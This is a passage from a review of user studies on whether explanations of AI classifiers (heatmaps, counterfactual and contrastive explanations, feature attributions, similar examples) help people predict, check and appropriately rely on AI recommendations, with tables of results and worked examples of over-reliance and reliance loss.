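This experiment comes closer than Lim and colleagues' to testing what a second explanation adds, because one group saw both types together. Adding alterfactual pictures to counterfactual ones helped, but adding counterfactual pictures to alterfactual ones made no significant difference. The results do not settle whether showing runner-up classes helps, since there were only two classes and neither explanation listed the features' contributions. They suggest that a display of "flu over cold" should include the cough and show that it supports both equally.

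### Stating the reasons

Im and colleagues also asked participants to describe how the classifiers worked. In the task with two classifiers, the most important difference was that one of them mistook cars for buses and trains. In the blur task, a simple pattern was that the classifier did not change its mind about pictures in which it had found no bus or train. The researchers counted how many people mentioned each point:

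| | No heatmap | SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| One classifier reacts to cars | 16.7% | 12.5% | 41.7% |
| Blur does not change a negative prediction | 83.3% | 12.5% | 33.3% |

Im and colleagues conclude that explanations helped people describe the classifiers more accurately. The table supports this only for the oracle heatmap, and only in the task with two classifiers. In the blur task, most people without heatmaps noticed the pattern, but most people with heatmaps missed it or did not think it worth mentioning. One participant with Grad-CAM heatmaps thought the classifier had trouble with vehicles at certain angles, and another thought it looked for streaks of similar colour. If there were six people per group, 83.3% is only five people, so the exact percentages mean little. Still, the difference between 83.3% and 12.5% is large even for such small groups.

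The heatmaps may have drawn attention to individual pictures. Among people who had heatmaps only while learning, 38.9% said they compared new pictures with similar earlier ones, compared with 5.6% of those who had heatmaps throughout. People in the second group mostly described how they read each heatmap. A designer could easily overlook this problem, because an explanation can be accurate for every case and still distract people from a pattern across cases.

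People who could state a pattern did not always use it. About half the pictures in the blur task had no bus or train. If the pattern held in the test, anyone who answered "no change" for those pictures and guessed on the others should have scored roughly 75%. The group without heatmaps scored 56.9%, although nearly all its members described the pattern.

Mertes and colleagues tested more directly whether participants understood the classifier's reasons. After the prediction task, participants rated how relevant four features were to the classifier. Two were relevant (whether the shoe had a shaft and whether it had a raised heel) and two were not (the width of the shaft and the colour or pattern). The groups did not differ significantly on this task, even though they had differed in how well they predicted the classifier's output.

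This is probably because people already know what distinguishes a boot from a sneaker. The group without explanations was good at picking out the relevant features from the start. An earlier experiment by Mertes and colleagues, which used a made-up classifier with numerical features that nobody could know about beforehand, had the opposite results. Alterfactual explanations improved people's knowledge of which features mattered but had no substantial effect on their predictions. Testing whether people understand a classifier's reasons is therefore not very informative unless those reasons differ from what people would guess. The correct answers for the shoes were also uncertain, because the researchers had inferred them partly from LIME and SHAP.

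### Recognising errors from the explanation alone

For a doctor, the most useful ability is probably knowing when the classifier is wrong. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) developed a standard way to test whether explanations of image classifiers help people recognize wrong predictions. They ran 19 studies, each with 50 participants recruited online. On average, participants had heard of machine learning or knew the basics.

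The researchers compared Grad-CAM with three classifiers built so that people can follow how they reach a prediction. They tested all four methods on photographs of 200 bird species, and tested Grad-CAM and BagNet on ImageNet as well. BagNet adds up evidence from small regions of the picture, so its heatmap for each class shows the evidence it used. ProtoPNet and ProtoTree compare parts of the picture with prototypes, which are small patches from training photographs. ProtoPNet adds up the similarities, and ProtoTree uses them to follow the branches of a decision tree.

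In the agreement task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. In the distinction task, they saw explanations for four classes and chose the class they thought was correct. The researchers hid the names of the classes in both tasks so that participants could not rely on what they knew about birds or objects.

| | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | Chose the correct class when the classifier was right | Chose the correct class when it was wrong |
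|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, birds | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% | 26.4% |
| BagNet, birds | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% | 32.0% |
| ProtoPNet, birds | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% | – |
| ProtoTree, birds | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% | – |
| Grad-CAM, ImageNet | 70.8% | 55.2% | 51.2% | 30.0% |
| BagNet, ImageNet | 66.0% | 64.4% | 38.4% | 26.0% |

On average, participants found about 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, meaning that people tend to believe a prediction when they see an explanation for it. They may be right, but the experiment does not show that the explanations made people accept wrong predictions, because no group judged predictions without explanations. The researchers reasoned that such a group would have no relevant information, since the class names were hidden. But people with no information do not necessarily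 answer "correct" half the time. They may assume that a classifier is usually right and accept 60% or 70% of its predictions.

The difference between the acceptance rates for right and wrong predictions is more informative than either rate alone, because a general tendency to say "correct" would raise both. With ProtoPNet, participants accepted right predictions 19.6 percentage points more often than wrong ones. The difference was 5.2 points with Grad-CAM on birds and 1.6 points with BagNet on ImageNet. The explanations therefore contained some information about errors, but often very little that people could use.

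In the distinction task, participants chose the correct class about 40% of the time on average, compared with 25% by guessing. Nearly all of this advantage came from cases in which the classifier was right. When it was wrong, one of the four explanations was still for the correct class, but participants chose it only 26% to 32% of the time. Heatmaps of the leading classes thus gave people almost no help in finding the right answer when the classifier had missed it.

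Participants who saw Grad-CAM or BagNet heatmaps also had to pick the class that the classifier had predicted. This should be easy with BagNet, because it always predicts the class with the most total evidence, which has the reddest heatmap. On birds, participants picked the predicted class 50.4% of the time when the classifier was right and 30.0% when it was wrong. Kim and colleagues infer that BagNet's heatmaps for competing classes look alike to people. Williamson and colleagues later measured this problem computationally for other heatmap methods. Participants who saw Grad-CAM heatmaps did better on birds, picking the predicted class 69.2% of the time when the classifier was right and 53.6% when it was wrong. When the prediction was wrong, they could often tell which class the classifier had predicted, but not which class was correct.

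Participants understood decision trees well enough to answer 86.5% of questions about a simple one correctly. But when they judged whether the predictions of ProtoTree, a prototype method, were correct, their accuracy was not significantly better than chance. Patches that the classifier scored as similar to a prototype often did not look similar to participants, whose own similarity ratings had almost no correlation with the classifier's scores (0.06).

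### What hiding the class names does

If participants in the distinction task could read "flute" under a picture of a flute, they would choose it without looking at the heatmap. Hiding the names prevents this, so the task tests how much information the explanations contain, and any result above 25% must come from them.

However, hiding the class names also removes information that users normally have. A doctor who sees the words "flu" and "cold" can check the evidence against what she knows about each disease. "Fever contributed most to class A, and sneezing to class B" would be much less useful to her. The experiment by Xie and colleagues shows that names can also give a heatmap meaning it would otherwise lack. Most participants could match two-stage contrastive heatmaps to a pair of labels, although this was an easier task with two options.

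On a real screen that showed class names, people would probably find the right class more than 40% of the time, partly because they could use their own knowledge and partly because the names would help them interpret the explanations. HIVE cannot separate these two effects. An experiment that did so would need to show one group four names without explanations and another group the same names with explanations. If the second group recognised more errors, the explanations would have helped beyond what the names alone provided.

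Kim and colleagues repeated the ImageNet studies with each picture labelled with the true name of what it showed, but they left the four candidate classes unnamed. When the classifier was right, accuracy in the distinction task fell slightly, from 51.2% to 49.2% with Grad-CAM and from 38.4% to 34.8% with BagNet. The researchers suggest that the label led people to prefer heatmaps that neatly covered the named object, which is not a reliable sign that the class is correct. These repeat studies did not test whether naming the candidates would help.

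The bird experiments are less affected, because most people could not have used the names of 200 species. Their results may apply fairly well to a patient who reads the names of two unfamiliar diseases, but poorly to a doctor, who would know the diseases.

### Heatmaps and similar examples

In the main study by Nguyen and colleagues, the 320 participants were members of the public. They saw a photograph, the name of the class predicted by an image classifier, and the model's confidence, and decided whether the prediction was correct. Before each question, they also saw a short definition and three typical pictures of the predicted class. One group received nothing more. Three groups also saw a heatmap, and another saw the three training pictures of the predicted class that were most similar to the photograph according to the classifier.

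One of the heatmaps was a decoy that a separate program made by marking the most eye-catching object in the photograph, without using the classifier. If people learned something about the classifier from a real heatmap, they should have done better with it than with the decoy.

| Shown with the prediction and confidence | Correct, ImageNet | Correct, dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 72.4% | 61.7% |
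| Grad-CAM heatmap | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation heatmap | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Decoy heatmap | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar examples | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, the three kinds of heatmap did not differ significantly, so the real ones were not detectably better than the decoy. Similar examples were significantly better than Grad-CAM and the decoy. Nguyen and colleagues describe a bee-eater that the classifier mistook for a lorikeet. The lorikeets shown as similar examples had blue and orange markings that the bee-eater lacked, so people could see that the prediction was wrong. The Grad-CAM heatmap just covered the bird.

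With dog breeds, the examples had the opposite effect. People who saw the examples or the Extremal Perturbation heatmaps did significantly worse than people who saw only the classifier's confidence. When the classifier confuses two similar breeds, the nearest examples of the wrong breed look much like the dog in the photograph, so the prediction seems correct.

A third of the pictures were photographs that the classifier got right, a third were photographs it got wrong, and a third were adversarial images, which someone has altered slightly to make a classifier fail. Because two thirds of the predictions were wrong, a person who rejected every prediction would have scored about 67%, which is higher than any group scored in the dog test.

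This mix is far from normal use, so Nguyen and colleagues also estimated the results for unaltered photographs in realistic proportions. They compared people's accuracy with that of a simple rule that accepted any prediction above a certain confidence. On ImageNet, the rule was right 80.8% of the time, compared with 84.8% for people who saw the confidence and up to 88.8% for people who also saw heatmaps. So heatmaps seem to help more when most predictions are right. But people shown explanations, except those shown the decoy, also tended to accept more predictions. When the classifier is usually right, accepting more predictions raises accuracy even if people are no better at spotting errors. On dog breeds, the rule was right 81.1% of the time, and only people shown similar examples did better, at 82.9%.

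In a small test, machine-learning researchers also did better with examples than with heatmaps. The six who saw examples were right 76.7% of the time, while the five who saw Grad-CAM heatmaps were right 68.0% of the time. Familiarity with heatmaps was evidently not enough to make them useful, although groups this small can differ by chance.

### Showing which parts match

Users who are shown similar examples may not know which similarities matter. In *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022) tried to correct this with two classifiers that compare patches of the photograph being classified with patches of training pictures. Each explanation showed up to five training pictures from the predicted class, with boxes marking five pairs of matching patches. For a photograph of a bird, one pair might be the bird's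 head and the head of a bird in a training picture.

The researchers analysed results from 709 people in groups of about 60. As in the 2021 experiment, participants judged whether a prediction was correct, but this time half of the predictions were correct, so someone who always gave the same answer would have scored 50%.

| Explanation | Correct, ImageNet | Correct, birds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.6% | 65.5% |
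| Similar examples | 75.8% | 64.8% |
| Examples from patch matching, boxes hidden | 77.7% and 77.6% | 64.1% and 65.7% |
| Examples from patch matching, boxes shown | 78.9% and 77.2% | 67.6% and 69.7% |

The lower two rows give results for the two patch-matching classifiers. On birds, people who saw the boxes did significantly better than everyone else. On ImageNet, people without any explanation had the highest score, and the boxes made no significant difference. This appears to contradict the 2021 finding that similar examples helped on ImageNet. However, all groups in 2021 used the same classifier, while each main type of explanation in 2022 came with a different one. The 2022 groups therefore saw different photographs and errors, and some errors may have been easier to spot.

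The comparison between hidden and shown boxes is more reliable because the classifier stays the same. On birds, showing the boxes raised users' accuracy by 3.5 points with one classifier and 4.0 with the other. This is reasonable evidence that people judge predictions better when they can see which parts of the examples match the picture, at least for unfamiliar classes.

The gain came from people rejecting more predictions. The bird group that scored 69.7% with the boxes rejected 53.5% of wrong predictions, compared with 41.2% for people without explanations and 33.2% for people shown ordinary similar examples. It also accepted fewer correct predictions, 86.0% compared with 89.9% in the group without explanations. In normal use this could lower users' overall accuracy. The bird classifiers were right about 85% of the time, and at that rate people would lose about 3.3 points of accuracy on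 correct predictions and gain only 1.8 on wrong ones. The boxes would still be worthwhile if accepting an error did much more harm than rejecting a correct prediction.

None of these experiments showed examples from the runner-up class. A user who compares a photograph of a bird with five examples of the predicted species can see whether it matches them, but not whether it matches another species better.

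### Recognising a bad classifier

Users may also need to recognise that a whole classifier is unreliable, not just a single prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues tested this with their classifier of messages about Christianity and atheism, which relied partly on the word "Posting", and a second one trained on the messages with many such misleading words removed. The first did better on test messages from the same source but worse on new web pages. People recruited online saw LIME explanations from both and chose which would work better in the real world. Most chose the second, although it had scored lower on the usual accuracy test.

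The experiment had no group without explanations, so it does not measure how much the explanations helped. However, predictions alone would have been unlikely to reveal the classifier's reliance on "Posting".

The heatmaps in the experiment by Im and colleagues were less revealing. Heatmaps for a classifier that detects trains and one that mistakes cars for trains will both highlight vehicles. People can already see from the pictures and predictions that the second classifier responds to cars, so a heatmap over the car adds little. Feature attributions therefore seem most likely to reveal a bad classifier when it relies on something clearly irrelevant, and less likely when it uses relevant features incorrectly. For example, a hypothetical flu classifier would be easy to catch if it gave weight to the patient's file number, but not if it gave slightly too much weight to fever.

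### Feeling that one understands

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Silva, Schrum and colleagues, 2022) measured how understandable people found eight displays, including one that explained the runner-up. The 286 participants read short passages and answered multiple-choice questions with suggestions from a simulated AI agent. One group saw no explanation, and others saw, for example, the importance of each feature, a sentence about the most relevant feature, similar past cases, or the probability of every answer. The "counterfactual" group read both which answer was second most likely and how the passage would have to change for the agent to choose it.

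Participants rated the counterfactual explanations, the sentences about a feature and the similar cases as significantly more explainable than the table of probabilities. The questionnaire covered transparency, ease of use and "simulatability", meaning how well participants thought they could predict the agent. They never had to predict it, so the ratings measure only how well they felt they understood it. The researchers wrote the explanations themselves and improved them through pilot studies, so software-generated explanations might be less clear.

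Participants who rated the explanations more highly also tended to answer more questions correctly. The ratings may reflect real understanding, or participants may have given higher ratings because they knew they had done well. They saw the correct answer and their total score after every question, and filled in the questionnaire at the end.

In other experiments, participants' ratings did not reflect their performance. Mertes and colleagues found that people were almost equally satisfied with counterfactual explanations (3.54), alterfactual explanations (3.65) and both together (3.58), but those who saw only counterfactual explanations were significantly worse at predicting the classifier's output.

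The participants in HIVE valued explanations even though they could make little use of them. Kim and colleagues asked them how accurate a classifier without explanations would have to be for them to prefer it to one with explanations. On average, participants wanted it to be 6.2 percentage points more accurate for low-risk uses such as identifying birds, and 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk uses such as self-driving cars. They rated their understanding of the explanation method at 3.7 on average before the task and 3.8 after it, between "fair" and "good". After they saw their scores, the average fell to 3.5. Several said they had done worse than they expected, and nobody said they had done better.

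## Whether users decide differently

A doctor who sees an explanation may accept the classifier's recommendation more often and still make as many wrong diagnoses as before. To tell a change in decisions from an improvement, researchers count several things separately:

- Switching is changing an initial answer after seeing the recommendation.
- Agreement is giving the same final answer as the classifier, for whatever reason.
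- Over-reliance is agreeing with a wrong recommendation, and under-reliance is rejecting a correct one.
- Appropriate reliance is accepting correct recommendations and rejecting wrong ones.
- Complementary performance is when user and classifier together are right more often than either alone.

A user's agreement with a recommendation does not show that it influenced them, since a doctor who agrees with a recommendation of flu might have diagnosed flu anyway. With two classes, a user who guesses will also agree with half of the wrong recommendations by chance.

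### More agreement, same accuracy

Suppose a classifier chooses only between flu and a cold and is right about 84 of 100 patients. Without explanations, a doctor accepts 95% of its correct recommendations and 60% of its wrong ones. With explanations, she accepts 97% of the correct ones and 70% of the wrong ones.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendations accepted | 79.8 of 84 | 81.5 of 84 |
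| Wrong recommendations accepted | 9.6 of 16 | 11.2 of 16 |
| Total agreement | 89.4 | 92.7 |
| Correct diagnoses | 79.8 + 6.4 = 86.2 | 81.5 + 4.8 = 86.3 |

With only two classes, rejecting a wrong recommendation always gives the right diagnosis, so without explanations the doctor correctly diagnoses 16 − 9.6 = 6.4 of those patients. The explanations lead her to 1.7 more correct diagnoses, but also make her miss 1.6 that she would otherwise have got right. A researcher who measured only accuracy would therefore see almost no effect, while measuring only over-reliance would show a harmful effect.

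The user agrees more often with both correct and wrong recommendations, and the effects on her accuracy cancel because correct recommendations outnumber wrong ones by about five to one. Each extra percentage point of agreement with correct recommendations therefore offsets about five extra points of over-reliance, meaning agreement with wrong ones. With a less accurate classifier, the same changes in behaviour would lower her accuracy.

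The doctor gets more than the classifier's 84 right in both columns. If she would get fewer than 86 right on her own, both columns show complementary performance. Complementary performance alone is therefore not evidence that the explanations helped.

If a model can predict flu, a cold or an allergy, a doctor who rejects a wrong flu prediction still has to choose between the other two. Showing her the runner-up might help with that choice, but an experiment with two classes cannot detect this benefit.

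### When the classifier is much better than the user

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) reviewed eight earlier results in which explanations had seemed to improve decisions. In all of them, the AI was better than the people who used it. In one experiment on fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51.1% of the time, the AI 87.0%, and people with the AI's help 74.6%. These participants would have done best by accepting every recommendation, so anything that made them agree more often would have raised their accuracy. The improvement therefore does not show that the explanations helped them judge individual recommendations.

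Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks and examples on which people and the AI were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 people online for three tasks. In two of them, participants decided whether a review was positive or negative. In the third, they answered logic questions like those on the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools.

| | Beer reviews | Book reviews | LSAT questions |
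|---|---|---|---|
| Possible answers | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Examples per person | 50 | 50 | 20 |
| AI alone | 84% | 84% | 65% |
| People alone, in pilot tests | 87% | 85% | 67% |
| Form of explanation | Highlighted words | Highlighted words | Written arguments |

### Explaining one class or two

Each condition had about 100 participants. One group worked without AI. The comparison group saw the AI's recommendation and its model confidence, which the researchers had calibrated for the reviews. Other groups also saw one of three kinds of explanation:

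- The top-class explanation supported only the predicted class. For a review, it highlighted the words that counted most towards that class, according to LIME.
- The top-two explanation also supported the second class, with its words in another colour.
- The adaptive explanation covered both classes when model confidence was low and only the predicted class when it was high.

For the reviews, another group saw adaptive explanations in which one of the researchers had picked a short, convincing phrase for each class. This was meant to show how much it might help to improve the explanations.

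For the adaptive explanations of reviews, the researchers set the threshold at the median confidence, about 89%. This separated reliable predictions from doubtful ones quite well, as the AI misclassified one of the 25 reviews above the threshold and seven of the 25 below it.

Participants who judged reviews learned after each one whether they had been right. They also earned a bonus for getting more than 90% right, which they could not do by copying an AI that was right 84% of the time.

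People were more accurate when they saw the AI's recommendation and confidence. On beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time, and those who saw both were right 89% of the time. Relative to people working alone, accuracy rose by 2.2% on book reviews and 20.1% on LSAT questions. Every group with AI support was more accurate than either people or the AI alone.

None of the explanations added a significant improvement:

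| Comparison of accuracy | Beer | Books | LSAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-class explanation against confidence only | p = 0.24 | p = 0.22 | p = 0.64 |
| Top-class against top-two explanation | p = 0.40 | p = 0.42 | p = 0.68 |
| Adaptive explanation against confidence only | p = 0.31 | p = 0.28 | p = 0.87 |
| Adaptive explanation, researcher's phrases against LIME | p = 0.19 | p = 0.43 | – |

With beer reviews, people who saw an explanation of the top class were right 88% of the time, one percentage point less than those who saw only the model's confidence. Given the size of the groups and how much individual scores varied, a true gain of more than about one point is unlikely. This is fairly strong evidence that explaining the top class has little or no benefit for this task. In 2026, Cohen and colleagues also found no significant difference between showing only an AI's answer to a visual puzzle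 and showing the answer with an explanation, though they had only 20 people per group.

### What happened when confidence was low

On beer reviews and LSAT questions, the top-class explanation raised users' accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, much as in the invented example. The top-two explanation changed accuracy less in both cases.

With book reviews, however, people who saw the top-class explanation did about 5% better when the AI was wrong than those who saw only the confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that this is because people found most of the AI's mistakes on book reviews obvious. After seeing a few, participants may have stopped trusting it. In a sample of written comments, 30% of participants with book reviews said they had mostly ignored the AI, compared with 23% for beer reviews and 11% for LSAT questions.

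When the AI's confidence was low, participants given adaptive explanations, which then covered both classes, agreed with the AI less often than those who saw only the top-class explanation. This was the intended effect, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly.

One reason is that even below the threshold, the AI was right on 18 of 25 reviews. If the second explanation made people reject an extra 10% of these recommendations at random, they would lose 1.8 correct answers on average and gain only 0.7. To benefit, they would have to become much more suspicious of the wrong recommendations than of the correct ones.

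The participants' ratings did not match their results. On beer reviews, 70% of those who saw adaptive explanations with the researcher's phrases found the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the confidence. The figures were 65% and 49% for book reviews, and 63% and 45% for LSAT questions. Fewer people said the explanations themselves were useful, particularly the top-two explanations. The researchers had not planned these comparisons and did not test them for significance.

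The written comments suggest that people rarely used explanations to catch errors. Of those asked about explanations, 42% mentioned using them, but only 5% said they used them to check the AI's reasoning. About 9% used the highlighted words to read faster.

### What the second explanation added

The review tasks provide little information about the effect of showing runner-up classes, because each task had only two classes. The top-two explanation therefore gave people a fuller view of the same evidence but no new information about the AI.

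If a review starts with praise and ends with a complaint, a reader who sees only the praise highlighted may stop before the complaint. Highlighting both makes this less likely, but the experiment found no significant gain in accuracy from doing so.

The LSAT task had four possible answers, so it had a real runner-up, but its explanations argued for the answers and did not describe how the AI had chosen between them. A researcher shortened a preparation book's explanations of the correct answers and wrote arguments of similar length and style for the wrong ones. Participants who saw the top two answers could read a plausible argument for each but still had to work out which was sound.

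This task comes closest to testing whether arguing for an alternative helps people decide, but it does not test feature attributions. It also had no condition that named the second answer without arguing for it, so if the top-two explanation had helped, we would not know whether people needed the argument or only the reminder that another answer was plausible.

### Relying too often or in the wrong cases

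The top-class explanation made people accept more wrong recommendations, but a reanalysis of the LSAT results suggests that they would gain little by simply trusting the AI less. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes relying on an AI too often from relying on it in the wrong cases.

They define the reliance level as how often people choose the AI's answer when it differs from their own:

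reliance level = probability (final answer = AI's answer, given that AI's answer ≠ user's own answer)

Suppose the doctor and the classifier disagree about 20 patients. The classifier is right about 12 of them and the doctor about the other 8. The doctor would get 12 right if she always followed the classifier. To get all 20 right, she would have to follow it for only those 12 patients, a reliance level of 12 / 20 = 60%.

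She follows the classifier for 14 of the 20 patients, a reliance level of 70%, and it is right about 10 of them. She keeps her own diagnosis for the other 6 and is right about 4, so she gets 14 of the 20 right in total.

She relies on the classifier too often, and also in the wrong cases. If she still followed it 14 times but chose the cases as well as possible, she would accept all 12 correct recommendations and only 2 wrong ones, and get 18 right. She therefore loses 20 − 18 = 2 correct diagnoses by relying too often and 18 − 14 = 4 by relying in the wrong cases. Guo, Wu and colleagues call the first reliance loss and the second discrimination loss. They express each as a share of the most she could gain by combining the two sources, here 20 − 12 = 8, so her reliance loss is 25% and her discrimination loss is 50%.

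In the LSAT task, participants relied on the AI more often than ideal, whatever explanation they saw, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss came from misjudging which of the AI's answers to accept. Explanations did not significantly reduce either kind of loss. People did better than they would have by always following the AI or always ignoring it, but achieved only a small part of the possible gain.

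The reanalysis changes the advice to designers more than it changes the original result. Explanations that make people more cautious in general would reduce the smaller loss, but people mainly need help telling the AI's good answers from its bad ones. This fits the results for low-confidence reviews, where people agreed with the AI less but were not significantly more accurate. But Guo, Wu and colleagues reanalysed only the LSAT task, so their finding may not apply to the reviews.

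The method is limited because participants in the original experiment saw the AI's answer before giving their own, so their unaided answers are unknown. The ideal decision-maker in the main analysis is also a very demanding standard, because it is assumed to know the patterns in the experimental data in advance. A second calculation with a less demanding ideal supported the same conclusions, but the exact size of the possible gain remains uncertain.

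Guo, Wu and colleagues also point out that an ideal decision-maker would not need an explanation, because she would already draw every possible conclusion from the input and the AI's answer. Explanations of this kind can help only because real people have limited time, skill and patience.

### Explanations that make checking easier

If the effort of checking a recommendation is the problem, explanations should help when they reduce that effort. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023) that people weigh the effort of checking against the risk of accepting a wrong answer. They tested this in five studies with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze.

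A simulated AI suggested an exit from a maze and was right 80% of the time. People working alone in pilot tests were right 83.5% of the time, so blindly following the AI was not the best strategy. Some participants also saw the AI's path. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it carefully would find the mistake.

The first study compared the suggestion alone with the suggestion plus a highlighted path. The path made no clear difference to over-reliance in small mazes (10 by 10 squares) or medium ones (25 by 25). In large mazes (50 by 50), it reduced over-reliance, and people were more accurate. This fits the theory, because a small maze is easy to solve without help, while following a highlighted path through a large one saves a lot of work.

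In the second study, some participants received the path as a list of moves, such as "left, up, right". The list contained the same information as the highlighted path but was much harder to check against the maze. In both medium and large mazes, people with the list accepted more wrong suggestions than people with the highlighted path. They did no better than people who saw no path.

The third study made errors even easier to see by changing the colour of the path after it went through a wall. None of the 15 people in this group accepted a wrong suggestion. This shows that people will reject a wrong recommendation when the error is obvious, but the group was too small to show that over-reliance would always disappear.

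In the fourth study, people relied less on wrong suggestions when each correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. In the fifth, participants could give up part of their payment to see the AI's path. They valued the highlighted path more than the list of moves, and valued it more in medium mazes than in small ones.

Vasconcelos and colleagues use their theory to explain why Bansal and colleagues found no benefit. The reviews may have been so easy to judge that highlighted words saved little effort, and checking the LSAT arguments may have taken almost as much effort as answering the questions. This is plausible, but neither experiment measured effort directly.

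The maze results also have limited relevance to classifiers. A path that reaches the exit without crossing a wall proves that the answer is right, but no feature attribution can prove that a diagnosis is right. A doctor can confirm that the patient has a fever and that fever added 2.0 to the flu score, yet the patient may still have a cold. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that methods such as Shapley values do not necessarily show users whether a prediction is correct.

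A contrastive explanation might still make some errors easier to find. If fever is the main reason the classifier ranked flu above cold, the doctor knows which measurement to repeat. Full lists of contributions for both classes would give her more to read, with no clear place to start. If so, explaining the runner-up should help when it identifies something she can quickly check, and should otherwise make little difference.

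### Fraud analysts at work

The experiments on reviews and mazes used simple tasks and people recruited online. Professionals with real cases might make better use of explanations. A 2021 experiment by Jesus and colleagues seemed to show this, because three fraud analysts who checked online purchases made more accurate decisions when they saw feature attributions.

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2024), repeated the experiment with the same three analysts under more realistic conditions. The analysts worked with real past orders that they had not seen before. They made several changes:

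- In the first experiment, half of the orders were fraudulent. Now 15% were, as in the analysts' normal work.
- Analysts could send a doubtful order to a senior colleague instead of having to accept or reject it.
- The main measure was the money lost through wrong decisions, not the share of correct decisions.
- Each condition had 500 orders, up from 200 or 300.
- Two new conditions showed meaningless explanations, one with randomly chosen features and one with irrelevant details, such as the seconds in the time of purchase.

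Percent dollar regret is the money lost to wrong decisions, as a share of the revenue the shop would have earned with perfect decisions. Blocking a legitimate $100 order counts as an $80 loss, because the shop may lose both the sale and the customer. Approving a fraudulent $100 order counts as a $300 loss.

| Shown with the order | Dollar regret | Average time | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Sent to a colleague |
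|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 9.5% | 79.2 s | 76.6% | 48.6% | 5.9% |
| Model score | 8.9% | 51.3 s | 82.2% | 49.3% | 2.2% |
| Score and TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 67.3 s | 81.9% | 38.4% | 3.2% |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 65.6 s | 80.9% | 40.5% | 2.8% |
| Score and LIME | 11.6% | 57.7 s | 83.2% | 38.7% | 2.6% |
| Score and random features | 9.0% | 56.3 s | 82.7% | 38.7% | 1.2% |
| Score and irrelevant details | 9.7% | 62.2 s | 81.2% | 29.9% | 1.6% |

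TreeSHAP, which computes Shapley values, and TreeInterpreter are attribution methods for models made of decision trees. None of the three real attribution methods significantly improved any measure compared with the score alone. Analysts took about 16 seconds longer per order with TreeSHAP and about 14 seconds longer with TreeInterpreter, both significant differences. The real explanations also did no better than the meaningless ones at reducing losses.

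The choice of measure matters because an analyst who approved every order would have been right 85% of the time, more often than any group in the table, but would have caught no fraud. If all orders had the same value, approving every order would have led to a dollar regret of about 13%, worse than in any condition tested.

Analysts were faster with the model score largely because they referred fewer orders to a colleague. Each referral added 600 seconds to the total time, so the fall in referrals from 5.9% to 2.2% of orders accounted for about 22 of the 28 seconds saved per order. Practice may also have helped, because analysts saw all the orders without a score first, then those with a score, and finally those with explanations, but it cannot explain why they slowed down again when explanations appeared.

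The earlier benefit did not appear under conditions closer to the analysts' real work. Because the researchers made several changes at once, we cannot tell which one removed it. The experiment included only three analysts, so it provides little evidence about how other professionals would behave. The lack of significant differences also does not prove that the explanations had no effect on losses.

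The analysts had only two classes to consider, fraudulent and legitimate. The display marked the features that supported each class in red and green, so it already included evidence against the prediction, but it did not help them. In interviews afterwards, they asked for information about how the highlighted features related to past decisions and for a screen that directed them to the relevant details.

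### What leads people to override the AI

Results like these show how often people reject a recommendation, but not why. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, 26 people thought aloud as they decided whether to follow an AI. Half judged whether someone earned more than $50,000, and the other half guessed which of five professions a short biography described.

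The participants first judged 16 cases alone, then judged them again with the AI's prediction and an explanation. For eight cases, the explanation was a LIME attribution. For the other eight, it was the two most similar cases from the training data, each shown with the AI's prediction and the correct answer. The AI was right in 10 of the 16 cases.

| | Income: correct | Profession: correct |
|---|---|---|
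| People alone | 61.1% | 60.0% |
| With feature attributions | 60.6% | 64.4% |
| With similar cases | 71.1% | 71.2% |

On the income task, people working with the AI outperformed both the AI alone and people alone only when they were shown similar cases. On the profession task, people shown feature attributions did slightly better than the AI alone, but not significantly better than people alone.

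Participants gave three kinds of reason for overriding the AI. Some had a strong view of the right answer, like one who knew that truck drivers can earn a good salary and ignored the prediction. Others disagreed with how the AI seemed to use a feature, such as the weight it gave to age. Still others noticed signs that the prediction was unreliable, most often that the AI had been wrong about both similar cases.

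The results differed most when the AI was wrong. In those trials, across both tasks, participants who had first answered correctly on their own abandoned that answer 18 out of 31 times after seeing a feature attribution, and 14 out of 38 times after seeing similar cases. Some participants said they deferred to the AI because they had no strong view of their own, although their first answers had been correct.

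People rarely reached the right answer when they and the AI had both been wrong. They did so 3 out of 47 times with feature attributions and 10 out of 40 times with similar cases. One reason is that a similar case could suggest an alternative. In 8 of those 10 instances, the AI had been wrong about at least one of the similar cases, and participants could see the correct answer. Similar cases also helped people keep a correct first answer. One participant rejected the AI's prediction of "teacher" because the biography resembled those of two professors.

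The attributions for biographies also showed evidence for alternatives, with words supporting the predicted profession in red and words supporting other professions in blue. But the display did not show which of the four other professions a blue word supported, so it could make a participant doubt "teacher" without suggesting "professor". A contrastive attribution would specify the other profession, though possibly the wrong one.

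This comparison does not show that any display of alternatives would work as well as similar cases. The similar cases came with correct answers, so they gave participants information that no attribution contains, about the world and about the AI's past errors. No group saw the prediction without an explanation, so the fall in accuracy when the AI was wrong may have come partly from the prediction itself.

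The sample was small, and most participants had a lot of experience with machine learning. Thinking aloud may also have made them more careful than usual. The study is more useful for its account of why people overrode the AI than for its exact percentages.

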